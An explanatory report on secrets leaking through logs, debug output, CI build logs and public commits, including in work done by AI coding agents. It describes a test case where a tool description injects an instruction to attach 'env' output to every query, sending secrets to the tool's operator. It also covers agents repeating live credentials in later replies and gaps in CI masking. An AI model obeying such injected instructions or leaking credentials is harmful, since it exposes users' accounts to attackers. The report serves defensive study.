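# Secrets leaked through logs, traces and debug output in software work done by AI agents

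## How secrets get into debug output

Debug output is anything a program prints or records to help people find faults in it, such as log lines, verbose messages, crash files and lists of running processes. It sometimes contains secrets. A secret, or credential, is a string that grants access to a system, such as a password, a private key, a token or an API key (the string a program sends to an online service to show whose account it is using). MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, received its entry on sensitive data in log files, *CWE-532*, in 2006. The entry still advises against writing secrets to logs. Logs often give attackers a second, less protected route to the same information.

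The problem now also arises with coding agents, which are AI models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop, acting on the results. They debug much as programmers do, by making programs print what they are doing, but the printed text reaches more places than it would if a programmer had printed it on their own screen.

### Why programs hold secrets and debugging prints them

A copied secret works as well as the original. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for one common kind of token, defines a "bearer token" as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without further proof. Passwords and most API keys work the same way in practice.

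Programs need such strings while they run because nobody is there to type them in. A job that compiles a sales report at two in the morning has to log in to the database by itself, so its operator puts the password where the program can read it. That may be a configuration file, a command-line argument, an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts), or a connection string (a single line containing the user name, password and server address). When the job fails, a programmer looks in these places first.

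Secrets commonly get into debug output through web requests. A program that calls an online service usually puts its token in a line of the request that begins with "Authorization", and a tool that prints the whole request prints that line too. Curl, a widely used program for sending requests, has a *--trace* option that saves all incoming and outgoing data to a file, and its manual warns that verbose output may include user names and credentials. Some programs put the token in the web address. Jones and Hardt advise against this, largely because web addresses often end up in logs.

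The command `env` prints every environment variable, including secrets such as a payment key along with harmless settings such as the time zone. Some skills, which are installable add-ons for agents, also print all their settings to help diagnose problems. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identifies this as a way for credentials to reach the model.

Process listings show which programs are running and, often, the full command that started each one. A password included in a command may be visible to other users of the machine. curl tries to blank such passwords out of the listing, according to its *Passwords* chapter. Moving the password into an environment variable doesn't always help. The PostgreSQL documentation discourages this for database passwords because some operating systems let ordinary users see environment variables through `ps`, which lists processes.

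*SlotGuard* (2026) reports a case found in an audit of agent session logs. An agent had printed a process listing while debugging. One of the listed commands contained shell syntax that means "use this variable, or the following value if the variable is empty", and the fallback value was a correctly formatted key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Secret scanners, which search text for strings that look like secrets, can easily miss a key like this because it is neither a standalone string nor a simple assignment.

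Error messages can repeat the input that caused them. MongoDB's *Can leak creds through errors from URI Parsing*, a bug ticket that the company marked critical and then fixed, describes a software library that included the whole connection string in the error it returned when parsing failed. Programmers who used the library had no particular reason to expect a password in the error, and could pass it on to their own logs. Atuin's *fix*, a proposed change to a tool that synchronises command history between computers, addresses a server that printed its full database address, including the password, whenever it could not connect. The change masks the password with four asterisks.

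### One failed login, with a person and with an agent

Take an invented case. A program should read yesterday's orders from a PostgreSQL database, and it fails at login. It gets its connection string from an environment variable named `DATABASE_URL`:

`postgres://reports:tulip-4471@db-test.example.com/orders`

Suppose an agent can't log in to a PostgreSQL database because somebody left the test server's address in the connection string, while the user name and password are for the production server. PostgreSQL reports only that password authentication failed for the user "reports", and its documentation suggests checking the password being supplied. The quickest way to check is to print the connection string, which puts the password in the debug output.

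When a developer runs `echo "$DATABASE_URL"` in a terminal to check a database setting, the password in the URL is on one screen for perhaps a minute. The shell history records the variable's name but not its value. The password goes further only if the developer does something else with it, such as pasting the output into a bug report.

A coding agent with the same fault to fix may well run the same command. From there the password takes this path:

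1. **The command runs.** The model writes a request for `echo "$DATABASE_URL"`. At this point it has only the variable's name. The software around the model, the harness, executes the command on the developer's machine.
2. **The harness captures the output.** The password arrives on stdout, or standard output, the stream to which a program prints its ordinary text. As Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, describe, harnesses such as Claude Code capture this stream and the separate one for error messages.
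3. **The text enters the context window.** This is the text that the model receives at each step, including the output of earlier commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows the format in OpenAI's agent Codex: the harness adds the output to a growing list, as an item tied to the command that produced it.
4. **The harness sends it to the model provider.** The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so the list goes there over the internet. Codex users can point it at a different server, which changes who receives the text.
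5. **The harness sends it again.** Codex sends the whole history with every request. If the model asks for the command in its fifth request out of forty, the password goes out in each of the remaining thirty-five. A new message from the developer continues the same list.
6. **The harness saves it.** Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, writes each message, command and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This stored record of a session is its transcript.

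The agent then corrects the address, as the developer did. But the password is now in a file and has reached another company's computers thirty-five times without anyone deciding to share it.

Bolin explains that Codex resends the full history with each request partly to support customers who have opted for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their data. Resending the history sends the password again each time, but it also means OpenAI does not have to store the conversation between requests. When the context window fills up, both Codex and Claude Code replace the conversation with a shorter version, which may or may not include the password. The transcript on disk is a separate copy, and branching a Claude Code session makes another, since the tool copies the history into the new session. When Claude Code hands the debugging to a subagent (a helper with its own context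 window), the main conversation receives a summary and not the raw output.

A model can reuse a password as long as it stays in context. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a group of test tasks in which an agent must first read credentials, for example to debug a database connection. Later in the conversation, the user asks for a harmless document listing the database host and service address, and the agent includes the live credentials. In another scenario, the harness logs every tool call with its arguments. When a user later asks the agent to look for a fault in that log, the agent repeats the credentials in its reply. Both scenarios were built for testing, so they show how credentials can leak, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

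An attacker can exploit the same persistence through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. Li and colleagues point out that a secret printed early in a conversation is open to any injection that arrives later. In the invented case, a web page that the agent opens an hour after the repair could contain an instruction to send the database password somewhere, a risk that doesn't arise with the developer's closed terminal window.

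### Printed, stored, readable, misused

People use "leak" for at least four events: a program prints a secret, a file or service stores the output, people the owner never intended to have access become able to read the stored copy, and someone uses the secret to get in. Only the printing happened in the developer's version of the failed login, while in the agent's version the harness also stored the password, and the provider may have too, depending on its terms. Neither version made the password public. That would take a further act or fault, such as publishing the transcript or setting the wrong permissions on a file. MITRE lists an example of wrong permissions in which verbose logging put administrator credentials into a file that every user of the machine could read.

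Studies of leaked secrets count different events, so a figure for one event shouldn't be read as a figure for another. Running a program and watching its output shows how many secrets it prints. Searching public files shows how many secrets are readable there, but gives little evidence of misuse. To measure misuse, an investigator generally needs the affected service's access records.

The four also do not always occur in order. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, includes a task in which the agent has to look up how many errors an ordering service recorded in a week. The lookup tool's description includes an instruction to attach the output of `env` to every query. An agent that obeys sends all the environment variables to the tool's operator, who records them. The shell fills in the values only after the model has written the command, so the agent's transcript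 could show only the unexpanded command and the error count. A search of the transcript would then miss the secrets, even though the operator has them.

In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out that established scanning works on stored files, whereas an agent's output may not be kept in a searchable form. They also note a lack of benchmarks that measure leakage under realistic development conditions. Counts of stored secrets therefore leave out an unknown number printed in agents' output.

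### Rates, denominators and live secrets

A count of leaked secrets means little unless readers know what it is a share of. Suppose a team's agents run 1,000 sessions in a month, with 50 commands in each, and 20 of the transcripts contain a secret printed by one command. The leak rate is 2% per session and 0.04% per command. If all 20 transcripts contain the same database password, the team has one secret to replace. If all the sessions belong to a single project, 100% of the team's projects leaked. All these figures are correct, so a writer can choose the one that alarms or reassures readers.

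Published figures vary just as widely. Li and colleagues confirmed 22 agent skills that print a real secret, which is 5.1% of the 433 suspicious cases they reviewed by hand and about 0.05% of the 48,682 skills in the registry they studied. Other research counts per commit (one saved change to the code), per repository (a project's code and its history) or per log. Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how many commits, logs or sessions a typical project has.

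The numerator needs the same care, because many strings that look like secrets are placeholders, documentation examples, or identifiers that grant no access. Li and colleagues counted a case only if a genuine secret value reached the output, which ruled out variable names, host names and partly hidden previews. A stricter test is whether the secret is live, meaning that the service that issued it still accepts it. The two counts can differ greatly. Jha and colleagues cite research in which commercial code-completion tools reproduced thousands of hard-coded credentials from their training data, at least two of which were still valid.

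Leaking a secret is more serious if the secret still works, because it gives access now. In the invented case, the password still worked, and the login failed only because the server address was wrong. If the login had failed because the password was out of date, the printed password might have been evidence of a bad habit, but it would have been useless unless the owner had used it elsewhere.

Testing has limits too, though, so a count of confirmed live secrets is best read as a minimum. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a service returns the same error code for expired, revoked and malformed tokens, so a researcher who gets that error can't tell a real secret that no longer works from a string that was never a secret. The standard's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. A researcher who tests it the next day will find it expired, although anyone who read the log within the hour could have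 used it. Many databases also accept connections only from inside a company's network, so an outside researcher can't test their passwords at all.

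## Secrets committed to public GitHub repositories

Researchers have better numbers for secrets in public code than for any other kind of leak, mainly because anyone can download the code. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing software, anyone can read a public repository and its earlier versions. A developer who commits a file containing an API key and uploads it to a public repository has therefore published the key.

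### The first large count

*How Bad Can It Git?*, a 2019 conference paper by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, draws on two collections of files. For the first, the researchers queried GitHub's search service every thirty minutes from 31 October 2017 to 20 April 2018 for phrases such as `api_key` and downloaded new matching files. In a test, this schedule caught about 99% of the files it was meant to catch. For the second, they searched a 4 April 2018 snapshot of 3.4 million openly licensed repositories, about 13% of the public total.

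The study searched only for secrets with a distinctive format, so that they could be told apart from other random-looking strings. It covered 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key. An Amazon access key ID, for example, starts with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. The study excluded passwords, which can look like anything, so the password `tulip-4471` in the invented database login would not have counted. Three filters then removed matches that were much more or less random than others of their kind, contained a common English word of five letters or more, or contained runs such as AAAA or ABCD. Together, the filters removed only about 1% of matches.

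That left 201,642 distinct secrets. The live search found a median of 1,793 distinct candidates per day. In the snapshot, 52,117 repositories, or about 1.5%, had at least one match.

Meli and colleagues never tried a key on the service that issued it, for ethical reasons. They call a secret "valid" if it is well formed, whether or not it was live. As a partial substitute for testing keys, they looked up 240 of the matches on GitHub and judged from context whether each was a real secret or something harmless, such as a test key. From that sample they estimated that 89% of the collection was sensitive.

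Of the secrets the study found, about 6% were gone from the current version of the code within an hour of discovery, 12% within a day and 19% after 16 days. Deletion did little good, because Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, keeps older versions, and none of the owners who deleted a secret but kept the repository had also rewritten its history. New files took a median of 20 seconds to appear in GitHub's search, so an attacker running the same queries as the study could have copied most of the keys before their owners noticed. The dependable remedy is to revoke the key, which means telling the service to stop accepting it.

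### GitGuardian's figures for 2025

GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, found 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits made during 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to its annual report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

GitGuardian counts more kinds of secrets than Meli and colleagues did. Besides keys with a recognisable format, it includes passwords, private keys and custom tokens, which it calls generic secrets. These made up 44.6% of the 2025 total. A machine-learning filter removes strings that only look like secrets, and the company measured the filter's precision at about 99% in internal tests.

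The filter substantially affects the growth figure. GitGuardian originally reported 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, the number that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites. For the new report, the company also ran an improved filter over its old data, which lowered the 2024 total to about 21 million. The 34% rise is measured from this lower total, while the rise from the originally published total is 21%. Reprocessing the old data was right, but the new filter excluded roughly a tenth of the secrets counted in the previous report.

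Public commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion in 2025, faster than the number of secrets. There were about 14.8 secrets per 1,000 commits, down from 15.7 the year before, so the record number of secrets reflects the growth in commits. GitGuardian also says that the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable, and gives part of the credit to push protection, a GitHub feature that blocks an upload when it recognises a credential in it.

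GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. The 2018 figure of 1.5% isn't directly comparable, because it covers only 19 kinds of secret. Among organisations' internal repositories, which are private, the share was 32.2%. GitGuardian thinks developers take less care when they expect no outside readers. That may well be true, but the company can scan internal repositories only with an organisation's permission, so the figure presumably describes its customers. Company repositories may also be larger and older than the average public one, and either would raise the share.

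People now also leave keys in configuration files for AI tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Of these, 2,117 worked when the company tested them. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides with instructions to paste a key straight into the file. These leaks come from agents' settings and don't require an agent to print anything.

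About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data occurred only outside code, in places such as the chat service Slack and the ticket system Jira. Another 68% occurred only in code, and 4% in both. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those only in code. According to GitGuardian, people often paste these secrets while troubleshooting in a hurry. The 28% is therefore the closest of its figures to a measure of secrets leaked through debug output, and a search of public commits would miss all of these incidents.

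### How long a leaked secret keeps working

Meli and colleagues could see when a secret disappeared from a file but not when it stopped working. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. If the same proportion stopped working each year, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

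Of the secrets found in 2023, 66% are still live, compared with 70% of those found in 2024 and 77% of those found in 2025. These are different groups of secrets, so the figures don't form a true survival curve, but they suggest that owners who revoke a leaked key mostly do it early, and that a key that survives its first year will probably survive the next.

Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog and so also has a commercial interest in detection, searched 224.6 million public repositories for *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). It used a snapshot that others had assembled for training language models. In late July 2026 it tested each candidate credential on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

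Truffle Security's figure of 784 days covers only keys that still worked when tested, so it doesn't show how long a leaked key typically lasts. It excludes keys that their owners had already revoked, and because the snapshot closed on 7 August 2025, even the newest credential had been public for almost a year by the time of the test. GitGuardian's retests are better evidence of how many secrets remain valid, because they follow a fixed group over time.

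In Truffle Security's data, just under 200,000 of the live credentials reached GitHub after push protection, which blocks pushes containing credentials it recognises, became the default. The company estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which those recognised credentials get into public code. But 51.8% of the live credentials have a format that it doesn't recognise.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in a single year, while Truffle Security found about half a million in all of public GitHub, because they counted different things. GitGuardian includes a secret in any public commit, even if the next commit deletes it, and includes passwords that nobody outside the organisation can test. Truffle Security looked only at the current version of each repository's main branch and counted only secrets it could log in with. GitGuardian's number is more useful for estimating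 how often developers slip up, though Truffle Security's would matter more to an attacker.

### Whether commits written with Claude Code leak more

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits co-written with Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Taken at face value, this would mean a coding agent roughly doubles the risk.

GitGuardian identifies Claude Code commits by a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message that gives an Anthropic email address. Commits with this line made up 0.4% of what GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. But plenty of AI-assisted work isn't marked. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 AI-written commits, which they identified by account names, email addresses and co-author lines, and they warn that AI use may leave no reliable trace in a repository. GitGuardian's 1.5%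 must therefore include some unmarked AI work, which would make a real difference look smaller than it is. The co-author line also doesn't show who wrote which part of a commit, since a developer can paste in a key by hand and then ask Claude Code to make the commit.

GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a credential. But the figure looks more like the number of secrets per hundred commits, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is also 1.5%. If so, a commit with five keys counts five times.

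GitGuardian's monthly figures are inconsistent with its annual one. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone, then fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, level with humans. But the annual figure of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the worst month, which is impossible for an average of the monthly rates. Because December accounted for 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million marked commits, the average would be only about 26 per 1,000 even if every other month had been as bad as August. GitGuardian must have used different counts or filters for the two series. Both show a higher rate than for humans for part of the year, but the inconsistency weakens the claim that the rate was "twice the baseline".

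Commit size could account for much of the difference. From April onwards, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, and a commit with twice the lines and twice the secrets has the same rate per line. GitGuardian says in one passage of its report that the sizes evened out by the end of the year, but in another that Claude Code commits remained "consistently larger". If the sizes did even out, then size and leak rate fell together, as one would expect if size was driving the leaks. GitGuardian connects the fall in the leak rate with the release of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, which also fits the timing. A change in users would fit too, since there were 22 marked commits in January and more than two million in December, and the people making them can't have been much alike.

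Differences in code length are unlikely to explain every security difference between human and AI code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and records who wrote each committed line. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, commits introduced about 3.8 times as many security problems per line as code that humans wrote themselves. However, this figure includes every kind of security problem that a general code analyser flags, and hard-coded secrets are only one kind.

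The type of project probably matters too. A weekend demo that calls a language model, a database and a search service may need three new keys, any of which could leak, while a bug fix in an established library usually needs none. If people use Claude Code more for demos, its commits will contain more secrets even if the agent handles every key as carefully as a human would. GitGuardian warns against reading the figure as proof that one assistant is reckless, and argues that people who produce code faster also repeat their insecure habits more often. That would explain a larger total, but not a higher number of secrets per commit.

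GitGuardian found that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, but inexperience may not explain the leaks. Using older data, Meli and colleagues compared the people behind 95,456 leaking repositories with those behind about 100,000 randomly chosen ones, and found only small differences in how much each group had done on GitHub. One leak they investigated, of Amazon credentials for a European government agency's website, came from a developer with nearly ten years' experience. But their data end in 2018, before anyone could build an application by describing it to an agent, so we can't infer much from them about people who have only ever programmed that way.

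A fair comparison would use commits made with and without an agent by the same developers, in the same repositories and months. It would count live secrets per added line and record who wrote each line. Liu and colleagues used part of this method, running code analysers on each file before and after a commit and counting only new problems on lines the commit had changed. But they left out configuration and test files, which are obvious places to look for keys, and had no human commits for comparison.

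On the evidence so far, Claude Code commits contained more secrets than human commits for part of 2025. Claude Code's larger commits may explain much of the difference, which had disappeared by December. Later models may behave differently again.

### Who adds the secrets to agents' pull requests

Counting marked commits can't show whether the agent or the developer added the secret. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied this question in *Trust but Verify?*, using 4,022 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) by five agents, including GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They examined only the added lines in files where security mistakes are likely, such as build settings and shell scripts.

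Two language models read the changes and flagged anything risky. On 376 changes that people had also labelled, the models had a precision of 0.908 and a recall of 0.775 across all kinds of risk. Sakib and colleagues then reviewed the 294 flagged secrets and kept the label for 272. Of those, only 74 (27%) were genuine, live credentials.

Humans had introduced 50 of the 74 and agents 24. Reviewers and security bots flagged only 14, so 81% got through unflagged.

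This is better evidence on responsibility than GitGuardian's comparison, but it has limits. Humans introduced 68% of the secrets, but comparing how often humans and agents leak them would also require knowing how many lines of code each wrote. If agents wrote most of the code, as seems likely in pull requests they opened, humans leaked far more per line. With only 74 cases, the 68% could also easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

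Even so, if humans supply most of the real secrets in agents' pull requests, they may also supply many of the secrets behind the 3.2% figure for Claude Code's commits. Plausibly, the agent writes code with a blank where the key should go, and the developer fills it in to make the program run.

Nearly three quarters of the strings that kept their label were not working credentials. If agents write more realistic placeholders than people do, a scanner that is accurate on human code could overcount secrets in AI code. GitGuardian's 99% precision figure doesn't distinguish between human and AI code.

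Sakib and colleagues also found some support for the argument about size. They flagged at least one risk in 53.6% of the pull requests with 1,000 lines or more, compared with 38.9% overall. However, 82% of those risks concerned the supply chain, such as installing a package without specifying an exact version, and had nothing to do with secrets.

### What commits leave out

These counts cover only what somebody committed to version control, so none of them measures debug output. In the invented database login example, the agent's repair changed only an environment variable, so there may have been nothing to commit. If the server address had been in a configuration file, the commit would have changed one line that contained no password, and a scanner watching GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

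The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected suggest how much of an agent's work never appears in commits. They contain about 2 million tool calls (requests by the agent to run a command, read a file and so on) and about 54,000 checkpoints, each linked to a commit, or roughly 37 tool calls per checkpoint. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands. Most of those just handle files or run Git, so not all of them are chances to print a secret, but any that did print one would normally leave no trace in the commit. In a quarter of the sessions, humans wrote all the committed code and the agent helped in other ways, including with debugging, so the authorship of the code would not show that an agent had been involved.

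In November 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which were still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including build outputs and the caches of programming tools. Of the machines, 59% were build servers rather than personal computers. The malware didn't reach the folders where agents keep their memory, so these counts exclude any copies there.

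Some debug output ends up in commits. Meli and colleagues can't say how much, because they grouped log files with spreadsheets and other data. The clearest example is the Python notebook, a document that stores code together with the results of running it. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, by Wiz, a security company that sells a secret scanner, describes a search of thousands of public repositories in which notebooks leaked more secrets than any other type of file. One developer followed the recommended practice of loading an API key from the environment instead of typing it into the code, but then printed the configuration to check it. The notebook saved the output, and the key went to GitHub with the rest of the file. Wiz didn't pick its repositories systematically, so the finding is better evidence of how such leaks happen than of how common they are.

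Agents can publish their working material in forms that are harder to search, such as screenshots. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that coding agents posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. A scanner that searches text for strings that look like keys would miss a password in a screenshot.

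## Secrets in the build logs of Travis CI and GitHub Actions

Many projects use continuous integration (CI), in which a service copies each new version of the code to a fresh machine, builds it, tests it and sometimes releases it. The service saves everything printed during this process in a build log. Anyone can usually read the logs of a public project, so a secret printed there can become public even if it was never committed.

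Most of the evidence comes from Travis CI and GitHub Actions. Travis CI was once the leading CI service for open-source projects on GitHub. GitHub Actions, GitHub's own service, became generally available at the end of 2019 and reached a similar level of use within 18 months, according to research cited in *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026).

### How a job gets secrets and who can read its log

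A job needs a secret whenever it has to log in to another service. In the examples given in *How Secrets Leak in CI/CD Pipelines* (Rahal, 2023), a job that puts new code on an Amazon server needs an Amazon key, and a job that publishes a package on npm needs an npm key. To keep these keys out of the code, the project's owner saves them in the CI service's settings and gives each one a name.

On GitHub Actions, a text file called a workflow lists the steps of each job. The workflow contains only a placeholder for each secret, such as `${{secrets.API_KEY}}` (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*). The runner, the program that carries out the job, fills in the real value when the job runs. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a job can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it as an environment variable or as an input to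 a step. GitHub also creates a temporary token for each job, called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, that the job can use to work on its own repository.

Once a secret is in an environment variable, `env` or a verbose command can print it during debugging. Travis CI's *Best Practices in Securing Your Data* lists other causes of leaks, including shell settings that print every command before running it, and Git, which can print a token when it fetches or uploads code.

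In *CI Knew There Would Be Bugs Here*, EdOverflow says build logs are open because open-source teams want to work in public. On Travis CI, a log is as visible as its repository unless the owner restricts access to the log.

GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default, according to its *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*. Owners of public repositories can shorten that to one day, and owners of private ones can extend it to 400 days. Travis CI kept its logs for much longer, and in 2022 outsiders could still read some from January 2013.

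### Travis CI from 2019 to 2023

People were searching Travis CI's logs for secrets long before anyone counted how many the logs contained. In September 2015, the company reported an attack on its API, the interface through which programs request data, and said it believed the attackers wanted GitHub tokens.

In 2019, EdOverflow and two other bug bounty hunters, who look for security faults in return for rewards, described how they had searched build logs for secrets. They downloaded the logs of projects run by companies that pay such rewards, and of personal projects run by those companies' employees, and searched them for words such as "token" and "password". Travis CI already masked secrets at the time, but the team still found many.

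The most serious finds were mostly GitHub tokens. One belonged to an employee of Discourse, which makes forum software, and gave write access to all of the organisation's public repositories. The team proved this by adding a harmless file to a rarely used repository. At a cryptocurrency company, a developer had put the command `cat deploy_key` in the build instructions, which printed the private key for several servers in the build log. Because the team chose its targets and described only its notable finds, its account can't be used to estimate how common such leaks were.

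In 2022, Aqua Security, a cloud security company, took a random sample of Travis CI build logs. Travis CI numbered its logs consecutively, and anyone could request one by number without logging in. Aqua Security's *Public Travis CI Logs (Still) Expose Users to Cyber Attacks* puts the valid numbers between about 4.3 million and 774.8 million. The company made about 8 million requests and found about 73,000 tokens, passwords and other credentials after cleaning the data.

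Only 42% of random requests returned a log. If that rate held for all 8 million requests in the sample, Aqua Security read about 3.4 million logs and found roughly 2.2 credentials per 100 logs. Later accounts often describe the sample as 8 million logs, which understates the rate at 0.9 per 100. The company's often-repeated figure of 770 million exposed logs also counts a range of log numbers, many of which had no readable log.

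It is also unclear how many of the 73,000 credentials still worked. Aqua sent its findings to the services that had issued the credentials, and some of these services confirmed that at least half were valid. Aqua assumed that at least 10% to 20% of the thousands of GitHub tokens were live. Most tokens in the logs were masked, but the masking was inconsistent. For example, logs often hid the value of a variable called `github_token` but showed the values of about 20 variables with similar names.

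Travis CI first told Aqua that access to the logs was "by design". A few months later, in September 2022, it made logs older than 365 days unavailable by default and began to require an authentication token for every log requested through its API. It also let owners restrict logs to people who can change the code, but this setting is off by default.

In January 2023 Travis CI added a compulsory scan. Two open-source secret scanners check each log shortly after the job finishes (Travis CI, 2023). One is Trivy, which Aqua makes and had used on Travis CI logs the year before. If either scanner finds a possible secret, Travis CI blanks out the whole line and gives the project's administrators a report, which stays available for seven days. Travis CI acknowledged that the scan would miss some secrets and raise false alarms. The scan also can't hide secrets from anyone reading the log while the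 job is still running.

Truffle Security checked the result that summer by downloading all 4.7 million public logs from the previous year and running its scanner TruffleHog on them, keeping only secrets that worked when tested (Rahal, 2023, *Does Travis CI leak secrets in 2023?*). It found 80 secrets in 6,690 logs, or about 84 logs per secret, because the same projects printed the same credentials in build after build.

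Rahal's conclusion that leaks have been almost completely eliminated is too generous. It compares 80 distinct live secrets with Aqua's 73,000, which include dead ones and possibly duplicates. The number of affected logs is a better basis for comparison. In 2023, 0.14% of logs contained a live secret. In 2022, there were about 2.2 credentials per 100 logs. If half of those were live, the rate fell roughly eightfold, from about 1.1 per 100 logs. If only 10% were live, it fell by about a third.

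These are rough estimates, since one log can contain several credentials and Aqua may have removed duplicates. Aqua also counted database passwords, many of which TruffleHog would have left out because an outsider can't test them. Leaks on Travis CI probably became less common, but by far less than the ratio of 73,000 to 80.

Rahal credits both the expiry of old logs and the new scans, but the retest can't show how much each contributed. Expiry doesn't make new logs any cleaner, so a real fall in the rate for new logs would have to come from the scans, better habits or a change in who was using Travis CI. The last is quite possible, because many projects had moved to GitHub Actions.

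Most of the remaining leaks came from a single setting that displays the values of a project's environment variables in the log. Travis CI lists these variables before a build starts and hides their values by default, but an owner can choose to display them. Rahal suspects that some owners did so without understanding the consequences. Most of the rest involved secrets embedded in structured text such as JSON, where the scanners apparently failed to recognise them. Truffle Security also met no limit on how fast it could download logs, so an attacker could have made the same search.

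### How masking works and what it misses

Masking means replacing known secrets as the service writes the log. Suppose the team in the invented database example runs its nightly report on GitHub Actions and saves the password `tulip-4471` as a secret called `DB_PASSWORD`.

1. When the job starts, GitHub gives the password to the runner. The runner passes it to the report program and also adds it to a list of strings to hide.
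2. The login fails, and the program prints `login failed for reports with password tulip-4471`.
3. The runner compares this line with its list and finds the password.
4. The runner writes `login failed for reports with password ***` to the log.

Travis CI masks secrets in much the same way, but it replaces them with `[secure]` and leaves values of three characters or fewer unmasked. On both services, masking changes only the log, so a coding agent running inside the job would still read the real password.

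The method depends on the printed text matching a string on the list. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that redaction isn't guaranteed, because a program can transform a secret in many ways. The table shows what would happen to invented values if the runner looked only for exact matches.

| Saved as a secret | Printed by the job | Shown in the log |
|---|---|---|
| `tulip-4471` | `tulip-4471` | `***` |
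| `tulip-4471` | `1744-pilut`, the password backwards | `1744-pilut` |
| `{"user":"reports","password":"tulip-4471"}` | `tulip-4471` | `tulip-4471` |
| `tulip-4471` | `heron-9025`, a session token received after login | `heron-9025` |
| nothing | `tulip-4471` | `tulip-4471` |

Rahal demonstrated the reversed case with an npm token on CircleCI, another service. Passwords are rarely printed backwards, but programs often encode them, for example to put them in a web address. According to an older edition of GitHub's guidance, masking also checks for common encodings such as Base64, which represents data in ordinary letters and digits. In its newer guidance, however, GitHub advises users to register the encoded version of a secret separately.

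The JSON example is a more likely mistake, because some services issue credentials as a JSON file and it is convenient to save the whole file as one secret. The runner then searches the log for the text of the whole file, so it does not recognize a password that the job extracts and prints. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, warns about this in workflows that use GitHub's `fromJSON` function. GitHub advises saving each sensitive value as a separate secret.

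Session tokens are harder to mask because they don't exist until the job is running. A job may send a password or long-lived key to a service and get back a temporary token, which nobody could have put on the list beforehand. The workflow can add the token during the job with the `add-mask` command, but somebody has to remember to include it, and it has to run before anything prints the token.

The last row of the table covers secrets that were never saved with the CI service. A developer may have typed a password into a test script, or the job may fetch one from a separate password store. Rahal gives the example of a project that keeps its passwords in an encrypted file and saves only the decryption key with the CI service. The service hides the key, but if the job decrypts the file and prints it, every password in it appears in the log. A team that encrypts its passwords this way can therefore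 have less protection than one that saves each password in the service's settings.

GitHub partly makes up for this by also hiding some unregistered strings. Its *Secrets reference* lists the types it recognises, including several kinds of Azure key, GitHub's own tokens, the "Authorization: Bearer" lines of web requests, and database connection strings. If the team ran `echo "$DATABASE_URL"` in a workflow, GitHub should hide the result even if nobody had registered it. It would not recognise `tulip-4471` printed by itself. Amazon access keys aren't on the list, despite their distinctive format.

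A runner can hide only the secrets that its current job uses, so if one job writes a password to a file and a second job prints the file, the second runner may not hide the password.

Masking can also reveal a secret that is an ordinary word. If the database password were `orders`, a log might show "reading table `***`", and anyone who knew the program could guess the missing word. Travis CI advises against secrets related to the name of a repository or branch, or to any other guessable string.

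### Files that jobs upload

A job can also upload files, which GitHub calls artifacts, such as compiled programs, test reports and logs from individual tools. GitHub stores them for up to 90 days, and on public projects outsiders can download them. Masking applies only to text that the job prints to the build log, so it doesn't protect artifacts.

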